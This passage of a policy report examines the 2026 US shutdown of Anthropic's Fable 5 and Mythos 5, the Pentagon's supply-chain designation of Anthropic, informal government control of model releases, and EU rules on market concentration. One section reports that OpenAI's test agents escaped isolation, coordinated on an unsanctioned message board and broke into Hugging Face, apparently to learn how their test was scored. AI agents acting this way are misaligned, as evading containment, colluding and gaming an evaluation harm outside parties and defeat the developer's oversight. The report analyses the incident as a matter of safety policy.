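The loss was probably small because developers had used Fable 5 for only three days, too short a time to rebuild their work around it, and could switch to the same company's next-best model without changing tools. The study measures only the loss from that switch. An order that removed every leading model, or a model developers had relied on for a year, could cause a much larger loss.

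### Did users move to Chinese models?

Critics of the order said it would help China. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the shutdown boosted Chinese developers of cheaper open-weight models. Gordon (2026) made a similar point four days after the order in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*. The claim can be tested with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies and publishes how many tokens (words or pieces of words) each model handles.

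*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, gives weekly shares for eight companies. In the table below, the row for other Chinese companies is the sum of the shares for DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent. GLM-5.2 is a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Share of OpenRouter tokens, June 2026 | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
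| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Z.ai (GLM-5.2) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Four other Chinese companies | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All five Chinese companies | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

Between the second week and the fourth, Anthropic lost 3.1 points of share and GLM-5.2 gained 6.7. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took Anthropic's lost share. But most of GLM-5.2's gain could have come from developers already using Chinese models, since the four other Chinese companies lost 8.5 points over the same two weeks and the combined Chinese share fell slightly.

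The table's rows add up to nearly 100 per cent in the first two weeks but only 95 per cent in the last, so some traffic is missing. If all the missing traffic went to Chinese models, their share rose by about 3 points. The zeros for Z.ai are misleading, because its older model GLM-5.1 was handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2 per cent of the total.

Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June. Over the next three days, two of which fell on a weekend, GLM-5.1 handled between 36 and 50 billion tokens a day, less than usual. Z.ai's daily traffic jumped to 262 billion tokens on 16 June, when it announced GLM-5.2, and to 600 billion the day after. Developers evidently responded to the new model. Some may have wanted a replacement for Fable 5, but the traffic data can't separate them from people who wanted to try a new and cheaper model. Graylin and Rosenwasser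 say Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June in response to the order. Even if the release came on 16 June, Z.ai can't have trained the model in the four days after the shutdown, although it could have brought the launch forward and shaped its advertising around the shutdown.

Anthropic's traffic is evidence against a mass departure. It fell from 5.95 trillion tokens in the week of the release to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June. Even without Fable 5, Anthropic was still handling over a fifth more than in the week before the release, when its share of total traffic implies about 4.6 trillion. Hua's figures also support this conclusion, since the share of the affected developers' pull requests that carried a Claude line dropped during the shutdown only to its pre-release level of 6.7 per cent.

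Chinese models' share of OpenRouter usage had been growing long before June. It rose from under 2 per cent of tokens in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. *One year of OpenRouter* (Codesota, 2026) put it at more than half of the tracked tokens in mid-April, two months before the order. Price explains much of the change. *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026) reports that Chinese open models cost 60 to 90 per cent less than the leading American ones, and that the American share of traffic fell from roughly 70 per cent to 30 per cent in a year. That decline averages more than 3 points a month, so even the highest estimate of the Chinese gain in late June would not stand out much from the trend. Digital Today linked the gap in mid-June to American companies' move away from flat-rate subscriptions.

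OpenRouter covers only part of the market. Its customers can change models easily, so it is a good place to look for a quick reaction, but large companies with long contracts would take longer to switch. Token counts also give cheap models more weight than their revenue would. Minevich notes that Anthropic had about 12 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter and roughly half of the spending. The data don't support the claim that the order sent large numbers of users to Chinese models in June, but they can't rule out a slower loss among companies that decided that month never to depend on an American model again.

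### How allies and customers responded

European governments had particular reason to feel exposed. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the order took it away within days (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, who cite the Peterson Institute's *Fable of the Mythos Saga*.

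The G7 governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give chosen countries access to the most capable models. It might spare allies another sudden loss of access. It would also let the United States decide which countries count as trusted, and Chatham House expects it to increase fears of a gap between countries inside and outside the scheme. Woodward and Rogoyski point to the United Arab Emirates, which has already accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership with the United States.

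Several companies used the shutdown to sell independence from American suppliers. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as a way to get frontier ability without the risk of export controls. The American defence contractor Palantir urged its customers abroad to use open-weight models to "control their fate". OpenRouter launched a service that combines several models to replace Fable 5. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advised companies to consider export controls whenever they buy AI services.

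These were mostly offers and advice from organisations with something to sell, and there is less evidence that customers acted on them. Most of Hua's developers moved to another model from the same company. *Quantitative Analysis* quotes an analyst who expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning that developers would add a Chinese model for some tasks and keep their American ones for the rest. That would still be a real change, because a customer who already has a second supplier can leave faster next time.

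Governments have fewer alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI programmes in which about 70 per cent of projects had at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. A country that builds its own data centre to avoid depending on American cloud companies often fills it with American chips. Most states can afford a domestic facility that runs open-weight models for sensitive government work, which costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody can remotely switch off a model that a government has already downloaded, but its safeguards are easy to remove, and the next version may not be free. China could also decide not to release its best models abroad.

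### The loss of cyber defence

The order may have weakened the defences it was meant to protect. Mythos 5 went to organisations looking for flaws in their own software, and those outside the United States lost access for longer than American ones. *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, from Keeping Pace News, describes an open letter in which critics warned that losing Fable 5 also weakened defenders in the United States and did little to hold back attackers.

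Woodward and Rogoyski give examples of how AI can help defenders. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that only attackers knew about, in time for programmers to fix it. IBM's annual survey found that organisations with extensive security automation saved more than $2 million on an average data breach, though some of that saving may come from being better run in other ways. Attackers are also improving. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that public models had made almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company 18 months earlier, but could now complete more than half of it, at a cost of about £65 per attempt.

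A ban on foreign users also hinders defenders more than attackers, because criminals and spies can use open-weight models or false accounts, while government agencies and banks will normally obey it. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the danger to countries without access lies mostly in the future, because most successful break-ins still result from poor basic security and an older model can handle much routine defence. Nobody has counted the flaws that went unrepaired during the 18 days. A short delay does harm only if an attacker finds the same flaw before the defender resumes work, so the direct damage was probably small. A year-long ban could do more harm because attackers would have longer to find unrepaired flaws.

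### The precedents of encryption and GPS

The US government has tried before to keep a valuable technology from foreigners. In the 1990s it classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export to stop adversaries from communicating in secret. The restrictions failed as researchers published the methods, programmers put them into free software, and industry lobbied for the right to sell abroad. By 2000 the government had largely dismantled the controls.

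Woodward and Rogoyski compare this history with open-weight models, which people can also copy at almost no cost. The comparison does not extend to Fable 5, because a competent programmer can rebuild an encryption method from a published paper, whereas Anthropic keeps Fable 5's weights on computers it controls. A ban on such a model cuts people off from its capabilities, at least until someone else trains one as good.

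Satellite navigation is a closer match for a closed model, because its users depend on a service that another country runs. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. Decades of alliance with Washington did not reassure European governments, so Europe built its own system, Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski think American assurances about AI will be even harder to believe, because the models belong to private companies with duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to the law.

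The GPS precedent also shows why a few weeks of traffic data can't settle whether the order will drive allies away, since a satellite system takes many years to plan, fund and launch. But it is harder for a government to secure its own supply of AI, because a navigation system remains useful for a long time once it is in orbit, while the cost of training a frontier model has risen by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year. The European Union plans four or five large computing centres, each with about 100,000 processors, which will have to be imported. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site alone has about 550,000.

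## US government control of model releases without a licensing law

For most of 2026, the US government influenced model releases through requests that companies had no legal obligation to accept, although the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a formal legal act. Critics call this de facto licensing, meaning that releases need government consent in practice even though no statute requires it. The White House denies that it approves releases.

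### The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its limits

The government's first clash with Anthropic concerned limits the company had set itself. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms forbade the Pentagon to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, but the company could not see how the Pentagon used the model or block forbidden uses. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

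On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

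Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designations on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo justified them, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by email that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

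Michael argued in a four-page memo that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during a military operation. He later added that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time to ask for exceptions to its limits, and that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in an operation. An army has good reason to avoid a supplier that might interfere in a war. But Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

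The dispute was over whether the government could punish Anthropic beyond ending its contract. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could buy its AI elsewhere. Anthropic had accepted that the military makes military decisions, and it had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

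| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
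| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Position in autumn 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the president's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the first designation were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She relied heavily on the officials' words. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and in his memo Michael had partly blamed the increased risk on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. She also ruled that they had denied it a chance to respond before punishing it.

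The appeals court in Washington had already refused in April to suspend the second designation. Anthropic had warned that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The court weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

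In September the same court upheld that designation. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" and had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, reports ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Anthropic had enforced its restrictions honestly and openly, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

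The September ruling matters for AI safety because developers build most safeguards into a model through training. On the majority's reading, a company can become a supply-chain risk by openly training a model to refuse dangerous tasks that the Pentagon wants done. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the decision could turn a tool for use against hostile suppliers into one for use against American companies whose restrictions hinder the government.

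In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but other agencies can still use Claude.

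### The refusal over Mythos Preview

Part of the government wanted to use Anthropic's newest model even as the company was being banned by another part. In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit software flaws, to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by the end of the month the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the supply-chain designation and use Mythos.

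Anthropic then proposed giving roughly 70 more companies access to Mythos. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the White House told Anthropic it opposed the plan, and Anthropic held back. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, on his blog thezvi, that the government's legal right to object was unclear, but that Anthropic would have been unwise to test it.

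Officials had security concerns, since each new user of such a model increases the chance that it will leak or be misused. They also believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its rivals, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Apart from any security risk, more customers would leave less computing power for existing ones, including government agencies. If this second concern decided the matter, officials were protecting their own supply at least as much as the public. The press reports don't establish which reason carried more weight.

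### The June executive order and GPT-5.6

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directed officials to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA director would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, developers could ask whether a model qualified and give the government access for up to 30 days before any outside partner received it. Officials and the developer would then choose the "trusted partners" who got early access.

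The order said that nothing in it authorised a mandatory licence or permit for releasing models. It also contained a standard clause stating that it created no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer could not sue under the order if officials took longer than 30 days or rejected a partner unfairly.

Ten days later the Commerce Department issued the export-control order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The administration had by then taken opposite positions on Anthropic's safeguards. In February it punished the company for keeping limits on the military's use of Claude, and in June it acted because officials considered the limits on Fable 5 too weak. Both times the government wanted the final decision on who could use the model and for what. Mondaq describes the combined policy as unfettered access for the government's own purposes and restricted access for users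 abroad. A company could not have satisfied this policy just by being more or less cautious.

OpenAI was affected within two weeks. On 26 June it released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI said officials had requested the restriction. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" because the company had planned to release the model to everyone. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

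Later in July CNBC reported that officials would have to approve the lists of companies admitted to Project Glasswing and to Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. One of them said the approvals would go through Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies", as quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*.

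The denial may be narrowly accurate, because nobody has produced a signed permit and OpenAI could legally have ignored the request. But it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6, in which a government request changed the timing and scope of a release. The claim about partner lists is less certain because it relies on anonymous sources.

### An unpublished framework and a published accord

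The White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start to use them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The large AI companies had read the framework, but open-source developers largely had not (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). A company that knows the test in advance can prepare its model, documents and launch date, while a competitor that has not seen the test may fail or lose time. In September, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework.

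The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, listed what outsiders did not know: which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters most to the allies that lost access in June.

By contrast, the government announced the contents of an accord that it reached with leading AI companies on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls over their models, staff to check those controls, outside auditors and a board committee to review the audits, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The accord has no formal means of enforcement, and President Trump called it "morally binding". In December, six of the companies agreed with officials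 to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet those dates, but the announcement includes no penalty for missing them.

### How discretion becomes control

A company that has trained a model to be good at finding software flaws cannot learn from any public document whether the model crosses the NSA's threshold, so it has to ask. Officials can lower the threshold for one company or raise it for another without outsiders noticing.

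If officials then request a delay, they do not have to give a reason. Without one, nobody can compare the company's treatment with that of its rivals, or tell whether the delay was due to a test result or a grudge.

The company may refuse, since the framework is voluntary, but refusal carries a risk. Let D be the cost of the delay, p the chance that a refusal leads to a formal order, and L the loss that the order would cause. A company that cares only about money gives way when

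D < p × L

In an invented example, a two-week delay costs a company $50 million and an order would cost it $500 million. The company gives way if it thinks the chance of an order is above 10 per cent, even if it thinks the officials are wrong. The June shutdown raised every developer's estimate of that chance, because it showed that the government was willing to issue such an order. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that Emil Michael, now a vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, has since said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate".

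When a company complies because of the threat, the government issues no order, so a court has nothing to review. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued in June that the president could not lawfully create a permit system without authority from Congress and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. That argument is strong against a formal permit but gives little protection to a company that has agreed to a request.

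### What critics object to

Cato argues that any president could now take a model off the market without giving reasons, and could use that power against a company whose product seemed "too woke". It considers the system a threat to free speech because officials who control a model's release can also influence the model's answers by putting pressure on the company. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, similarly argues that when the government is the only obstacle to a company's revenue, officials can demand concessions unrelated to safety.

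Companies have some recourse to the courts, though Cato says they have none. Anthropic sued over the February measures and won against most of them, and a customer challenged the June order. But Lin's judgment came six months after the February measures began, whereas the June shutdown lasted 18 days. Lin also had unusually clear evidence, because the president and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic on social media as they announced its punishment. An official who quietly delayed a model under a secret threshold would leave far less evidence.

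Neil Chilson, a policy analyst cited by Mowshowitz, argued that informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour companies with connections. He thought the refusal over Mythos did little harm in itself but worried about the precedent. Several later decisions, including the request to OpenAI, followed the same pattern.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* is more sympathetic to licensing but still calls the June order the "worst version" of it. Officials acted without a formal test or an agreed threshold, and only after customers had begun to rely on the model. In the newsletter's view, they used export law as a pretext to stop the release to everyone, including Americans. An official had told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which supports that reading.

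### The case for acting without Congress

Before the government took control, Anthropic and OpenAI chose the first users of their most capable cyber models at their own discretion (Quartz, 2026). Critics of government control often overlook this. A hospital that Anthropic left out of Project Glasswing had no right to an explanation and could not appeal to a court, and its patients could not vote out the company's managers. Transformer accepts that private companies should not decide what risks society bears. Government officials at least answer to an elected president, and Congress can question them.

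The danger was also real. Anthropic itself had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and one of the system's harshest critics, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Members of Congress introduced bills on frontier AI during 2026, but none had become law by early December. If officials had waited for a law, nobody outside the companies could have held back a model like Mythos for at least eight months after it appeared. Mowshowitz supports a formal review of the most capable models and blames the improvised methods on years of refusal to prepare for one. On that view, the government had to choose in June between a bad procedure and none, partly because it had earlier opposed AI regulation.

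These points justify giving officials some power to stop a release, but they do little to justify the secrecy. There are grounds for classifying the benchmark, because a list of the hacking tasks that alarm the NSA could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass the test. But the government could have published deadlines, the definition of a trusted partner and a right to written reasons in August without revealing any test questions.

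### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence that AI developers need outside enforcement comes from OpenAI's tests. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

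OpenAI's customers had little reason to demand better containment, because the damage fell on Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in the test. The usual economic argument for regulating pollution applies here, even to a developer with good intentions. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", but its controls had failed to keep the agents inside the test.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, has opened its own investigation of several AI companies. A lawsuit addresses some of the critics' complaints about the federal system, because the state has to make its accusations in public and prove them, and OpenAI can answer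 before a judge decides. But although a court can order a company to pay for a break-in, it could not undo a release that gave thousands of criminals a powerful hacking tool. California's suit came four months after the attack, and its allegations remain unproven.

The attack also exposes a gap in the federal framework, which focuses on the weeks before a model reaches outside partners. The agents did their damage during a test, so delaying a public launch would not have stopped them. To prevent a repeat, an outside body would need to check how developers contain models during training and testing. The September accord comes closer to this because it covers controls during training and is meant to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies signed it more than two months after the attack.

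### Power used and power available

The measures of February and March are the clearest case of officials using a security power for another purpose. No one disputes that Hegseth threatened the supply-chain label to win contract terms, and Lin found that officials then used it to punish criticism. Her finding is limited evidence because it is the judgment of one trial court, and the appeals court rejected Anthropic's challenges to the parallel designation, including its constitutional ones. The measures make abuse of the release power more plausible, but they are not an example of it, because they concerned what the government and its contractors could buy rather than what a developer could release.

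The evidence about releases is weaker. Officials' interest in Anthropic's scarce computing power suggests a mixed motive for the Mythos refusal. The June order hit a company that the administration was fighting in court, and Transformer found it hard to tell whether safety concerns or hostility motivated it. Officials also limited GPT-5.6 even though OpenAI had recently agreed to supply the Pentagon, which suggests that hostility alone does not explain the restrictions.

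Other warnings describe only how officials could abuse their control. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples, in which officials name the Republican Party's national committee a trusted partner before an election but leave out the Democratic one, or hold back a model to help a company in which the president's family has invested. Neither it nor Cato cites a case in which officials traded a release for a political favour. The advantage for large companies that have read the framework is more than hypothetical, even if officials never intended it, but nobody has measured its size.

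The lack of known abuses is only weak reassurance, because the secrecy that makes abuse possible would also hide it. If the government published when each company asked for access and when it received it, outsiders could at least check whether the government's critics had waited longer than its friends.

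## European privacy and AI rules and market concentration

The European Union publishes its technology rules and maximum fines in advance, which leaves officials less room for favouritism than the US government's private requests do. Critics argue that this approach helps the largest firms, because they can easily absorb compliance costs that could ruin a small firm. The best evidence on this claim comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018. Regulators can fine a firm that breaks it up to 4 per cent of its annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher.

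### Websites kept the biggest vendors

Most websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos. When someone opens a page, the browser contacts the vendors' servers and often sends them an identifier for the user, which counts as personal data under GDPR. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded these contacts to find out which vendors each site used. They started from the 2,000 most visited sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, and scanned 27,303 sites up to 14 times between May and December 2018. Their browser appeared to be in France, so GDPR covered how the sites handled its data.

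The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the law took effect and about 12.4 a week later. To see whether large vendors lost less than small ones, the economists used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index:

HHI = Σ s_j²

Here s_j is vendor j's percentage share of all links between sites and vendors. The index is close to 0 when many small vendors share a market and reaches 10,000 when one vendor has the whole market. The index rose from 146 to 171 that week.

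| Change from just before the law took effect | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors per site, all types | −15% | 0% |
| Concentration, all types | +17% | +1% |
| Advertising vendors per site | −24% | −6% |
| Advertising concentration | +25% | +6% |

Google and Facebook account for the increase in concentration. Without them, the index fell from 46 to 43. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 per cent of the time. Concentration rose by similar amounts whether or not sites used a tool for privacy notices and consent requests, so Johnson and colleagues attribute the increase to the sites' choices rather than their visitors'. A site may have kept Google because its product was better, or because a large company seemed less likely to cause legal trouble.

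EU regulators did not fine anyone over these practices until the end of 2020, and in a survey 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked staff, money or technical resources. Websites first reacted to the threat of a fine and may then have relaxed when none came. The recovery is hard to interpret because vendor use had grown by about 6 per cent in the year before the law and would probably have kept growing anyway. Johnson and colleagues also had no unaffected comparison group, since sites outside Europe must obey the law when they target Europeans. They trust the first week's figures most, because other trends had little time to interfere. Their index counts links to websites, so it doesn't show whether Google raised its prices or earned more.

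When regulators did impose fines, the largest fell on the largest firms. The French regulator fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million in December 2020, then fined Google and Facebook a combined €210 million in January 2022. It fined the newspaper site lefigaro.fr €50,000.

### The missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger and longer-lasting loss among mobile apps. It followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The store held 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and lost about a third of them during 2018. Around 100,000 apps had been leaving each quarter, but 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018. The rate of new app releases fell by 47 per cent.

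Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself. Google announced a minimum technical standard in December 2017, then deleted apps whose developers had not updated them. The number of apps in its store fell by 116,654 on one day, more than a month before GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always cleared out old apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, and it had shrunk by a similar amount before the law.

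The data on app exits do not show whether the privacy law or Google's own clean-up caused them. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as a user's location or contacts, were almost twice as likely to leave within a quarter as those that did not (29.7 against 15.6 per cent). The law could explain this gap, but so could Google's removal of apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. Among apps made in the EU, 42 per cent left within a year, compared with between 38 and 50 per cent in each of six distant countries, including India and Japan. Janßen and colleagues conclude that the law affected every part of the world, but a worldwide clean-up by Google would produce the same pattern.

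The evidence on new apps is stronger. New app releases fell by about half on Apple's store as well, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. The decline began before May 2018 on both stores, which is consistent with developers anticipating the law, though a maturing app market could also have contributed. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. So the law caused at least some of the losses, but the estimate that it drove out a third of all apps is probably too high.

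The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. This matters for market concentration because losing apps that people barely used would not by itself make large firms more powerful. Developers cannot easily predict which apps will succeed, so a cost that deters weak ideas also deters some that would have become serious competitors.

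### Why a fixed cost favours size

Janßen and colleagues explain the fall in new apps with a simple model in which a developer launches an app only if its expected revenue exceeds its development cost. GDPR raises the cost and lowers the revenue, because advertisers pay less when they know less about users. Part of the cost is fixed, since a firm needs legal advice and a data protection officer whether it has a thousand customers or a billion.

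Let F be the fixed cost of compliance, R the firm's yearly revenue and v the compliance cost that rises in proportion to revenue. The cost per euro of revenue is then

F/R + v

Suppose, with invented figures, that complying with a rule has a fixed cost, F, of €2 million and a variable cost, v, of 1 per cent of revenue. A small firm with revenue of €10 million pays 21 per cent of its revenue, while a large firm with revenue of €10 billion pays 1.02 per cent. If both had a profit margin of 15 per cent before the rule, the small firm now makes a loss and the large one keeps a margin of about 14 per cent. A large firm's fixed costs are usually higher because it has more products to check, but even if they were a hundred times higher, it would pay only 3 per cent of its revenue.

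The maximum fines also weigh more heavily on small firms. The AI Act's two limits, 3 per cent of turnover and €15 million, are equal at a turnover of €500 million, as are GDPR's. Below that, the fixed amount applies, and it is a larger share of turnover for smaller firms. A firm with a yearly turnover of €10 million could in theory be fined 150 per cent of it, against 3 per cent for a firm above €500 million. A fine that size is unlikely in practice, because the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

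### How the AI Act treats general-purpose models

The AI Act reduces this bias by reserving its heaviest duties for the most advanced models. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if training it took at least 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, images or video and competently perform a wide range of tasks. The figure is a guide, and a model below it may still qualify. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

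Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations if its abilities or impact are equivalent. Providers of these models must notify the Commission and must assess and reduce large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the ordinary duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

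The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it must first share its preliminary findings and let the provider respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A provider that refuses a request to restrict or recall a model therefore gets a hearing before it is fined. Anthropic did not get a hearing before the June 2026 order took effect.

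Providers had to comply from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise them until 2 August 2026. A week before that date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on schedule.

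### The first months of enforcement

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls private talks about compliance its "first tool of choice" and says it keeps fines and recalls for cases that talks do not resolve. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the Commission's first formal requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August.

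Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that she named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients and said Chinese companies also received questions. Her numbers suggest that Mondaq's figure of "more than 30" companies, which it gives for the copyright group, is closer to the total for both groups. No fine or recall had become public by early December.

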